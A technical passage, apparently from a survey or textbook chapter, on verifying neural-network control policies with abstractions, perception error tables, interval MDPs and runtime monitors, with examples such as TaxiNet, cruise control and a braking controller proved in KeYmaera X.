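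Bacci and Parker group states into regions with flat sides. For each group, an optimisation program bounds the network's outputs, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action. If any of these ranges is too wide, they split the group and try again. They then use the equations of motion to find, for each action, a region that contains every state the system could reach from the group. In the resulting interval MDP, each choice stands for a part of a group, so choosing one amounts to guessing which part the real state is in.

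The highest failure probability in this model is an upper bound on the real one. At every step, the real state lies in one of the parts and the real probabilities lie within the intervals, so the maximum over all parts and allowed probabilities cannot be lower than the real failure probability. The model also counts a whole group as failing if any state in it fails, which can only raise the result.

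The model counts a group as failing if any state in it fails, which is one reason why its minimum need not be a lower bound on the real failure probability. Suppose a pole fails beyond 12 degrees and the policy always brings it to 11.5. If one group covers 11 to 13 degrees, the model fails with probability 1 for any choice of probabilities from the intervals, although the real pole never fails. Another reason is that Bacci and Parker minimize only over the probabilities and still use the worst part of each group. If failure has probability 0.3 from one part and 0 from another, the minimum for the group is 0.3, even for a run that starts in the safe part. A true lower bound would have to use the best part of each group and count a group as failing only if every state in it fails.

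The tests covered three systems, all using small networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. The table shows some of the results. A lower split threshold means narrower probability ranges, and "merging" means replacing a new group with an earlier one that contains it.

| System | Steps | Groups | Split threshold | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
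| Bouncing ball, few starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, more starting states | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, more starting states | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

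The bounds for the cruise controller differ by a factor of 20, so most of the 0.62 comes from the abstraction. Under the smaller bound, the car hits the one ahead with probability at most 0.031 within seven steps, but the bound doesn't apply beyond that. The horizons are typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours.

Part of this looseness comes from the intervals themselves, because the worst case can shift probability towards the most dangerous successor. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) study systems subject to random disturbances and add bounds on the total probability of reaching clusters of successors. Another of their models gives each cluster a fixed probability and leaves open only which member the system reaches. They prove that both models give tighter guarantees than an interval MDP with the same groups, and that the fixed-probability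 model gives the tightest.

### Images that preserve the best policy

A model with extra behaviour is adequate for proving safety, but the best policy in it may be poor in the real system. An MDP homomorphism, as defined by Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, removes the extra behaviour by requiring equality. A map f sends states to abstract states, and for each state s a map g sends its actions to abstract actions. Two conditions must hold:

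- the abstract probability of moving from f(s) to an abstract state under g(a) equals the total probability of moving from s, under action a, to any state in that group;
- the abstract action earns the same expected reward as the original one.

Since g can vary from state to state, the map can use symmetry. In a square grid with the goal in the north-east corner, moving east from a square below the diagonal through that corner is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image above the diagonal. This symmetry reduces a 5-by-5 grid with no obstacles from 25 states to 15.

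A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting less. Ravindran and Barto show that a homomorphic image preserves the best achievable value, and that the best policy in the image translates back into a best policy for the original. But *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that the image need not preserve the value of other policies. For example, a policy might move toward the goal from one square and away from it from the mirror-image square, and a single abstract state can't represent both. Verifying a finished policy therefore also requires it to treat grouped states alike. Jin and colleagues' training guarantees this within a cell, but the system usually moves differently from different states in a cell, so their model is an over-approximation rather than an exact image.

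Exact equality is rare in practice. An approximate homomorphism gives each abstract action the average probabilities and rewards of the actions it represents. The loss in value from using the resulting policy in the original system is then at most

2/(1 − γ) × (Kr + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × Kp/2).

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Kr is the largest error in expected reward, δ is the range of rewards in the abstract model, and Kp is the largest total error in the transition probabilities for one action.

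Suppose moves east in the grid succeed with probability 0.9, moves north succeed with probability 0.8, and a failed move leaves the robot where it was. The abstract model uses 0.85 for both, so success and failure are each off by 0.05, and Kp is 0.1. If the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, Kr is 0 and δ is 1. With γ at 0.5, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 2. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 9 out of a possible 10, so the bound is almost useless. The real loss may still be zero, since a policy only has to rank the actions correctly.

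The bound is even less useful for safety. Engineers could deduct 1 for a failure and treat the value as a failure probability, but the two are equal only without discounting (γ = 1). Ravindran and Barto point out that the loss can then be unlimited.

Taylor, Precup and Panagaden (2008) define a distance between states that bounds how much their optimal values can differ, and use it to construct approximate homomorphisms. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) bounds the loss for groupings that violate its conditions for exactness. Parts of a task may have a useful homomorphic image even when the whole task does not. In Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms*, a robot must collect an object from each of five similar rooms, and one abstract room represents all five.

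### When the equations are wrong

All these guarantees depend on knowing how the system responds to an action. Jin and colleagues say that the equations of safety-critical systems are generally known, and Bacci and Parker assume that each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. In the large-cell Mountain Car example, the model lets the car reach positions up to 0.4. If a steeper slope than the engineers assumed takes the car to 0.41, the model doesn't include that step. The smaller cells in the real proof leave much less room for error. That proof still held with a margin of 0.0001 in position at every step, but the researchers allowed no margin in velocity, which would be off if the figure for the engine's power were wrong. The pendulum proof held with an error of 0.1 in angular velocity.

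*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls the assumption that a discrete abstraction can model the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that most methods need known or accurately approximated equations. They list wrong models and changing environments among the open problems.

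One response is to estimate the probabilities from data. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) builds an interval MDP from recorded data and derives a policy that meets its specification with at least a required probability. Because the data are finite, the guarantee holds only at a given confidence level.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the intervals while the policy is learning and uses them to build a shield, a program that blocks actions that look too risky. If an action is estimated to have a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield is safer, but it can stop the learner from collecting the data that would narrow the interval.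 The shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores risks already taken, so the total risk over a long run can exceed the limit.

Sound intervals need a lot of data. If a model has 100 possible steps and engineers want to be 99% sure that every interval is correct, they can allow each one a 0.0001 chance of being wrong. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a step that occurs in 10% of 1,000 attempts gets an interval from about 3% to 17%.

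Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment doesn't change and that engineers know in advance which steps are possible. If the environment does change, old data can hide the change. Suppose a step occurs in 10% of the first 10,000 attempts, and then its probability rises to 50%. After another 100 attempts, the pooled estimate is 10.4%, with an interval from about 8% to 13%, which excludes the true 50%. Discarding old data would help, but the intervals would widen again.

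### When the policy keeps learning

Further training changes the policy even if the equations remain correct. For a policy trained on cells, engineers can run the new network on every cell that the old search reached. If every action is unchanged, the proof still holds. If some differ, engineers need to recalculate only the steps from those cells and from any newly reached cells. Bacci and Parker's bound still holds after an update if the new probabilities stay within the old intervals, but checking this means solving the optimisation problems again for the new network.

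*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates in advance how far a safe policy's weights may move during further training. It takes a finite set of states and a list of the unsafe actions in each. It then finds a range around each weight such that any policy within the ranges prefers a safe action in every state with at least one unsafe action. Ugare and colleagues had a formula of this kind only for a network's last layer. After each training step, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

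The method checks a set of ranges by requiring the safe actions in each critical state to have a combined probability above a threshold. With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 3/4. If the combined probability exceeds 3/4, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/4, and the unsafe action has a probability below 1/4. The policy always takes its most probable action, so it takes a safe one.

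One of the tests was Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. Anisimov and colleagues trained policies on one layout, retrained them on another, and then tested them on the first layout. The table gives averages over ten repetitions on a 4-by-4 grid.

| Retraining method | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe runs, old layout | Success on the new layout |
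|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Weights kept within the proved ranges | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Unrestricted retraining made the policy unsafe in only 12% of the critical states, but nearly every run on the old layout passed through one of those unsafe states. In a second game, retraining made the policy unsafe in a similar share of critical states, but every run stayed safe, so testing complete runs would have missed the problem. The guarantee covers only the old layout, and the agent may still fall into a hole on the new one. The method also requires listing every critical state, so it works only for finite problems.

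*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* calls the usual practice of training a policy and then verifying it "computationally brittle" when conditions change. It proposes building on safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of models that all fit the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is provably better in every one of them. Existing methods for safe policy improvement need a lot of data and work only on small problems.

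## Camera-guided taxiing with perception replaced by error probabilities

The policies in the control tasks above received exact measurements, such as a car's position and speed. Many real systems have to estimate such quantities from camera images, and the estimates can be wrong. A common test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a controller steers it back towards the line.

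### Why images are hard to model

To prove that such a system is safe, engineers need to know which inputs the network might receive in each position. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because the network's five inputs are the positions and speeds themselves. A TaxiNet image has 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. Nobody has a formula for calculating these from the aircraft's position, because they also depend on the light, the weather and the camera. A verifier can prove that small changes to one image leave the network's answer roughly the same, but a safety proof must cover every image the camera might take from, say, 2 metres left of the line.

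One response is to search for failures in a flight simulator. For *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a Berkeley team let TaxiNet steer a simulated aircraft for 30 seconds at a time from many starting positions. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Such a search can find violations, but it can't show that there are none.

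Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes this method for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The generator turns a position, a heading and two random numbers into a picture of the runway, so a verifier can treat the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. To make verification feasible, the researchers had to shrink the images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and replace the generator with a smaller imitation, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). The proof covers only the pictures that this smaller generator can produce, and a real camera may take others. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still describes verifying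 vision-based systems as "largely open".

### A table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. To fill in the table, they only need to run the network on images whose true positions they know, so the network's size does not matter.

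TaxiNet has 24 layers, and its estimates are off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. The researchers divide the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, which together cover 8 metres on either side of the line. They also divide the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right), which together cover 35 degrees either way. Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. The table for the heading looks like this:

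| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 images, and the network classified 4,748 of them correctly, a probability of 0.675. The network recognises a left heading much better than a right one, which the researchers suggest may be due to the camera's position on the wing. For the aircraft's position, the network identifies the correct band in 84% of images taken from the centre but only 25% of those taken from the far left.

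The controller and the aircraft's motion are simple enough to write down as rules. If the aircraft turns left while heading straight, it moves one band to the left and ends up pointing left. If it then turns right, it straightens out in the same band. Combined with the table, these rules form a Markov chain with 15 ordinary states (five bands times three headings) plus failure states.

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight. The network estimates both correctly with probability 0.842 × 0.675, or 0.57. Some wrong estimates lead to the same command, so the aircraft continues straight with probability 0.61. It wrongly turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. After a mistaken right turn, it is in the right-hand band and pointing right. If the controller then orders it straight ahead twice, it leaves the taxiway. This sequence has probability 0.266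 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.009.

### Failure probabilities and the runtime guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues check whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway (within 8 metres of the line) and whether it keeps its heading within 35 degrees of the line, beyond which it would be hard to steer back. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, calculates the probability of each failure within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this takes less than 0.1 seconds.

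They also add a runtime guard that checks each image for signs that the network is likely to be wrong. To build it, they ran the network on 5,554 separate images and recorded the values of the neurons in its last layers. They then used a decision-tree program to look for combinations of values that occurred only when the estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such rule has eight conditions and matched 755 images, all with bad estimates. If an image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten discarded images in a row, it aborts.

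The guard passes 82.1% of the 11,108 images. On these, the network identifies the correct band 65.78% of the time, up from 62.39% without the guard, and the correct heading 76% of the time, up from 69.99%. But in the band just right of the centre, accuracy falls from 65.8% to 62.8%.

These small gains have a larger effect on safety. Following the published model by hand for four steps, from the centre and heading straight, gives these probabilities:

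| Failure within four steps | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| The aircraft turns too far | 0.029 | 0.013 |

Without the guard, a little over 2% of the remaining runs fail at each later step, so about a third of all runs fail within 20 steps. The model is far too crude to predict how often a real aircraft would fail, but it is useful for comparisons, such as the one between the two columns.

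The guard rejects an image with probability 0.179, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. The calculated probability of that is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. This treats each new image as an independent draw, but a picture taken a moment after a rejected one shows almost the same scene in the same light, so the guard will probably reject it too. If repeated readings always gave the same result, the system would abort with probability 0.179 at the first step.

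### What the calculation assumes

Păsăreanu and colleagues state two assumptions: the images the network receives follow a fixed distribution, and the 11,108 test images are representative, independent samples from it. The Markov chain adds a third assumption because it draws a new estimate at every step using only the aircraft's current state. Given that state, an error at one step doesn't change the probability of an error at the next. To keep the model simple, the researchers also treat errors in position and heading as independent of each other, though they note that a table for pairs of position and heading would be more precise.

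In the table, none of the 398 images from the far left led to an estimate on the right, so this mistake has probability 0 in the model. But a mistake with a probability of 0.75% would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in 398 images. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the abstract model may lack a step that the real system has.

The researchers account for uncertainty in the probabilities with a program called FACT, which calculates confidence intervals for the final result. Within two hours, FACT could handle only very short runs (a setting of 4, against 30 for PRISM), and only after the researchers removed the steps with no observations. In a shorter test, removing those steps barely changed the intervals.

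The model of the aircraft's motion isn't an over-approximation either. In the model, a turn always moves the aircraft exactly one band, but a real aircraft might or might not cross into the next band, depending on where in its band it starts. Jin and colleagues' method for policies trained on cells would have included both possibilities. The probabilities for TaxiNet are therefore estimates, with no guarantee that the real ones are lower. The model also can't be used to check Boeing's requirement of 1.5 metres, because its central band reaches 1.6 metres from the line.

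### Why one table for all conditions goes wrong

Suppose a network misreads 10% of images in bright light and 40% in the dark, and that half of all runs take place in each. A table built from all the images together gives an error rate of 0.25. Now suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway if the network makes two errors in a row. The true probability for two given steps is

0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.005 + 0.08 = 0.085.

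For two errors in a row, the pooled table gives 0.25², or 0.0625, which is about a quarter too low. For three in a row, it gives 0.0156, less than half the true probability of 0.0325. The relative gap grows with the number of consecutive errors because long runs of errors happen almost entirely in the dark.

Pooling can also overestimate the probability of failure. If a single error in two steps is enough for a failure, the true probability is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.415, while the pooled table gives 0.4375. Whether the pooled result is too optimistic therefore depends on how the system fails. Pooling is dangerous for a controller that recovers from single mistakes, as a good one should.

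The average error rate of 0.25 is correct in both calculations, but the model omits the lighting, which lasts from one step to the next. After one error, the aircraft is probably in the dark, so another error is more likely than 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the probability of darkness after one error is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8, which gives the next error a probability of 0.34. The pooled table would be right only if the lighting were chosen at random before each picture. As with a spurious counterexample, the fix is to split the abstract states, here into bright and dark versions.

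### Separate tables for bright and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides Boeing's images for TaxiNet into bright and dark ones and builds a table for each group. The network recognised the heading in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Among the dark images in which the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, the network judged both position and heading correctly in 499, but placed the aircraft in the centre heading left in 621.

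The researchers then modelled 40-step runs consisting of two 20-step stretches, each in either kind of light. For each combination of lighting, they calculated the highest failure probability for three sets of starting positions. In each set, the aircraft starts in the stated position with probability at least 0.9, and the remaining probability can lie anywhere.

| Lighting | Starts in the centre, heading straight | Starts in one of the middle three bands | Starts on the far right |
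|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled table | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The pooled result of 0.307 is close to 0.29, the average of the all-bright and all-dark results, so it is a reasonable forecast for a mix of bright and dark flights. But it is ten times the true figure for a bright day and not much more than half the true figure for a dark one, and an airport deciding whether to allow the system at night needs separate figures.

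The 2023 model would give a probability of failure over 40 steps of more than a half, even from a perfect start, while the pooled 2025 model gives 0.307. Much of the difference probably comes from the error tables. Watson and colleagues use a single table for position and heading, which preserves the connection between the two errors.

Changing the order of the stretches requires no new model checking. For each stretch, the researchers calculate a matrix of the probabilities of ending in each ordinary state from each starting state, and a list of the probabilities of failing from each starting state. Suppose an aircraft that starts a stretch in state A fails with probability 0.2, ends in A with probability 0.6 and ends in B with probability 0.2, and one that starts in B fails with probability 0.1. Over two such stretches, the probability of failing from A is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or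 0.34. The calculations for all the stretches took about 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time.

Operators often can't predict the order of conditions. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting positions from which the probability of failure on any single stretch is at most some limit, and to which an aircraft that survives the stretch always returns. The limit then applies to every stretch in turn, whatever the order. For TaxiNet they found such a set with a limit of 0.306 per stretch, so the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − 0.694^k. This bound is valid, but it rises to 0.52 for two stretches and 0.84 for five, so it quickly becomes too high to be useful.

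The same method works for conditions other than light, such as the kind of track segment for a simulated race car that steers by laser scanner. From a good start, the car's probability of failure was at most 0.338 over four left turns, 0.069 over four right turns and 0 over four straights. A designer could therefore allow the car on clockwise tracks first and work on its left turns.

Watson and colleagues write that their error probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the models are so coarse. Their method also requires an expert to list all the conditions and collect images for each, so a condition missing from the list, such as fog, has no table. Within each condition, the method still assumes that errors are independent. If "dark" includes both dry and wet taxiways, the table for darkness still pools the two. The model switches from bright to dark all at once, and the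 researchers leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work.

### Intervals that allow for limited data

Even a table for a single condition can mislead, because its probabilities are estimates. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with an interval, which makes the model an interval MDP like Bacci and Parker's. Their system is an emergency brake for a car approaching a stationary obstacle, and the car brakes only if a neural network has detected the obstacle.

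The researchers divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and widen the estimate in each bin twice, for two separate reasons.

The detection rates are estimated from a limited number of images, so each has a confidence interval, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method. This method guarantees at least the stated confidence for any sample size. All the intervals have to be right at once, so 95% confidence in a model with 20 bins requires 99.75% confidence in each interval.

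The detection rate also changes within a bin. In one experiment, the researchers used an artificial detector whose true rate they knew. Between 30 and 40 metres, its probability of detecting the obstacle falls from 0.62 to 0.38, with an average of 0.5. As more data is collected for this bin, the confidence interval narrows around 0.5 and eventually excludes the rates at both ends of the bin. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across the bin (here 0.24) and extend the interval by that amount on each side.

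Wider bins contain more images, which narrows the confidence intervals, and they make the model smaller, but the detection rate varies more within each bin.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies between the lowest and highest values the model allows. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection rate does. This largely held in their experiments, but they give no general argument for it.

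They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and the network YOLO11 as the detector. To build the model, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 images with known distances. To estimate the true crash rate, they made another 500 runs with the brake working, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the rate is probably between 0.62 and 0.70.

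For every bin width tested, the full method gave a range that contained the true rate. Without the extension for changes within bins, it did so only with narrow bins. An earlier method, which uses the plain estimates as probabilities, never did. Setting the intervals directly from the fitted curve worked well for the artificial detector, whose rate follows exactly that type of curve, but failed for YOLO11 with narrow bins.

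The brake is obviously unsafe, and the test shows only that the model describes it correctly. The ranges can also be very wide, especially for wide bins. The 181,000 images come from only 500 runs, and neighbouring images in a run look almost the same, so they contain much less information than 181,000 independent images would. The confidence intervals assume independence and may be too narrow. The braking model also assumes that successive detections are independent once the distance is known, but if the network misses the Prius in one image because of a reflection, it may well miss it in the next ten.

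### Testing the model in a new environment

Intervals say how much uncertainty the data leave, but only about the environment in which engineers collected the data. The test for changed environments in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, mentioned earlier, addresses this. It is the last step of a three-step method:

1. Abstract. Divide the system's states into cells, record the errors of the state estimates in each cell, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each range of error. Use the known controller and equations of motion to work out which cells the system can reach next. The result is an interval MDP.
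2. Verify. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
3. Validate. Use runs from the new environment to calculate how probable it is that its error probabilities lie inside the old intervals.

In the last step, the researchers use Bayesian statistics. For each cell, they start with a belief that favours no particular error probabilities and update it with the new data. In an example with 11 ranges of error, the new runs produced 3, 7, 11 and 7 errors in four of the ranges and none in the others. The method adds 1 to each count, which makes a total of 39, so the most common range has an expected probability of 12/39, or 0.31. The updated belief also allows other values, which become less likely the further they are from 0.31. A program then draws many samples from this belief, and the cell's score is the fraction that fit inside all of its old intervals.

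In the main experiment, a simulated robot must come within 2 units of a target in a 12-by-12 arena, in fewer than 100 steps and without hitting a wall. It knows its own position exactly but sees the target's position with random errors. The researchers divided the arena into 576 cells and recorded 200 estimates in each. From these data they proved, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a point nearer the target. In 1,000 simulated runs in the same environment, the robot always succeeded.

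The guaranteed success rate depends strongly on cell size. In a separate comparison, it was 0.036 with cells 1 unit wide, 0.067 with 0.8, 0.695 with 0.75 and 0.9998 with 0.5. The low rates here come from the abstraction, not the robot. The model checker took 8 seconds for the widest cells and 15 for the narrowest.

To test the validation step, the researchers added a constant error to the robot's view of the target. They then used the median score of all the cells as the environment's score.

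| Environment | Constant error | Success rate | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four data sets | 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Changed, ten versions | 2.45 to 3.00 | 0.505 down to 0.025 | 0.0000 in all ten |

The method separates the two groups perfectly, but they are easy to tell apart. The robot has to come within 2 units of the target, so a constant error of 2.45 or more makes it aim at a point outside the goal. The researchers left out smaller changes because they couldn't reliably classify them as inside or outside the model. Engineers would most need help with these smaller changes, since a large drop in the success rate soon becomes obvious without statistics.

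The median is a weak summary. It describes the typical cell, so a change that affects a tenth of the cells may hardly move it, even if every run passes through those cells. The researchers chose it because cells with little new data get very low scores, which would determine the minimum. But their theorem about new environments requires the error probabilities in all cells to lie inside their intervals at once. If two independent cells each score 0.75, the probability that both error probabilities lie inside their intervals is 0.56, and for hundreds of such cells it is practically zero. Even the minimum is higher than this joint probability. A median of 0.75 is therefore better read as a similarity score than as the probability that the proof holds in the new environment.

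A low score doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, since the cause may be harmless, such as a better camera.

Raising the confidence level widens the intervals computed from the original data. New environments then fit within them more easily, but the model checker has to cover more bad cases, so it proves a lower success rate.

The researchers also tried the method on Mountain Car, with a network that estimates the car's position from a noisy picture. In their examples, a level of noise like that in the experiment led to an error of 0.25 on a track 1.8 units long. They divided the states into 1,008 cells and proved that, from two starting points, the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991. In both cases the car starts close to the goal, at or near its top speed. One starting point is 0.25 units away, and the car covers up to 0.07 units per step. The results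 therefore leave out the harder part of the task, backing up the opposite slope. The researchers name size as the method's main limitation and suggest using smaller cells only where needed.

All of this happens before the system is deployed in the new environment. Comparing the model with the running system requires other tools.

### Assumptions that make any network safe

The methods so far start from measurements of a particular network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and Mangal, with two colleagues, also work in the opposite direction, asking which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produced them.

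One approach models only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and lets the perception network's estimates take any value at any time. A program searches backwards from the failures and removes every estimate that could lead to one. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. A network is safe in the model if it satisfies this assumption and can cause a failure if it doesn't. The analysis uses no images, so it doesn't assume that a data set is representative or that errors are independent.

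For a version with three bands and three headings, the program reduced a model with 99 states to an assumption with 7. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre, heading straight, and a wrong estimate makes it turn right, so that it is now in the right-hand band and pointing right. Turning further right would exceed the permitted angle, and going straight would take it off the taxiway. The next estimate must therefore be one of the three (out of nine) that make the controller turn left. Two of these, including "in the centre, heading right", are wrong but lead to the same command as the correct one.

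Engineers can use such conditions as training goals that are easier to meet than perfect accuracy, and Boeing is using them to help define requirements for the network. Engineers can also turn the conditions into a runtime monitor that checks the network's estimates and aborts before a forbidden one reaches the controller. In the model, the aircraft then never leaves the taxiway. This guarantee doesn't depend on the error table, but the table is still useful for calculating how often the monitor would abort. The researchers found that over long runs the probability of an abort tends towards 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait for a pilot, but a monitor like this would be much less useful for a system with no safe way to stop.

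The monitor's small size also suggests how it works. With 101 bands and three headings, the assumption has 301 states, and in every version the number of states is three times the number of bands, minus 2. The aircraft can reach exactly that many positions in the model. The monitor never receives the true position, but the model aircraft starts at a known point and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the monitor can compute the position from the commands it has received. A controller with this information could steer the model aircraft without a camera.

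On a real taxiway, small differences in each turn would add up, and the monitor's calculated position would soon be wrong. To keep the guarantee, engineers would have to include every possible outcome of a turn in the model. The monitor would then have to allow for several possible positions and forbid every estimate that is dangerous at any of them. It would abort more often, and after enough steps there might be no estimate that is safe at every possible position.

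## A proved braking controller and the monitors that check it on the road

Engineers who know a system's equations of motion can reason about them directly, without dividing the states into cells as the TaxiNet models do. The resulting model, called a hybrid system, combines a controller's discrete decisions with the continuous motion between them. The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic to prove properties of such systems, and the program KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

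### When the car may still accelerate

Suppose a car must stop before a fixed point, such as a closed level crossing. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small model of this task, with a train instead of a car. The controller decides at least every T seconds whether to brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the car could do so for T seconds and still stop in time.

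A car with speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. If it first accelerates for T seconds, it travels vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + AT. In total it needs

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, with acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. It travels 2.0 metres while accelerating and then 40.8 metres while braking from 20.2 m/s, so it may accelerate only if the point it must not pass is at least 42.8 metres away.

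The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every control cycle preserves. Here the invariant is that the car could still stop in time if it braked now:

- It is true at the start by assumption, since no controller can save a car that starts too close.
- If the car brakes, its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it travels, so the invariant stays true.
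- If the car accelerates, the rule has already ensured that it can still stop after T seconds. If the next decision comes sooner, the car needs less distance.

If the invariant is true, the car has not passed the point. The argument covers trips of any length and all positive values of A, B and T, whereas Jin and colleagues' search over cells sometimes covered only the first part of each run.

When the car may either brake or accelerate, the rule doesn't determine which it does. Engineers call such a rule a control envelope. It over-approximates every controller that obeys it, so the same proof covers a hand-written program and a neural network.

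On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 m/s² and need about 70 metres to stop. If it follows the old rule and starts braking 42.8 metres from the point, it passes the point at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). As with the delivery robot's retrained planner, the proof is still correct but no longer describes the real system.

### Deriving a monitor from the proved model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, turn a proved model into a runtime monitor. The monitor compares two consecutive sets of sensor readings and checks whether the model could have moved from the first to the second. They derive it in three steps:

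1. Write down the claim that some run of one control cycle leads from the old readings to the new ones.
2. Simplify the claim with the rules of the logic, which turn each decision into a list of alternatives and replace the equations of motion with their solution.
3. Keep whatever the theorem prover can't establish in advance. This remainder is ordinary arithmetic on the readings, and it becomes the monitor.

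For the car, the monitor would check that:

- at most 0.1 seconds have passed;
- the car either braked at 5 m/s², or accelerated at 2 m/s² when the old readings permitted it;
- its speed and position changed by the amounts that follow from that choice;
- its speed is not negative.

If the run began in a permitted state and every pair of readings has satisfied the check, the car has not passed the point. This is the safety argument for homomorphic images, applied to a single run as it happens. The delivery robot's monitor could look up each step in a table, but the car has infinitely many possible steps, so its monitor needs formulas.

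Mitsch and Platzer call this a model monitor, and they also derive two others. A controller monitor checks each decision before the command reaches the engine or brakes, and replaces any forbidden decision with an action proved safe, which here is braking. A prediction monitor checks whether the invariant would still be true after the next cycle if the motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

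The first two monitors were tested on a simulated water tank that must not overflow. The controller ran every 2 seconds and was deliberately unsafe. At 4 seconds it set the inflow too high, and the controller monitor drained the tank instead. From 12 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow raised the water level by a tenth of the tank's height over one cycle. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the controller's decision was allowed. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the tank stayed safe because the disturbance was small.

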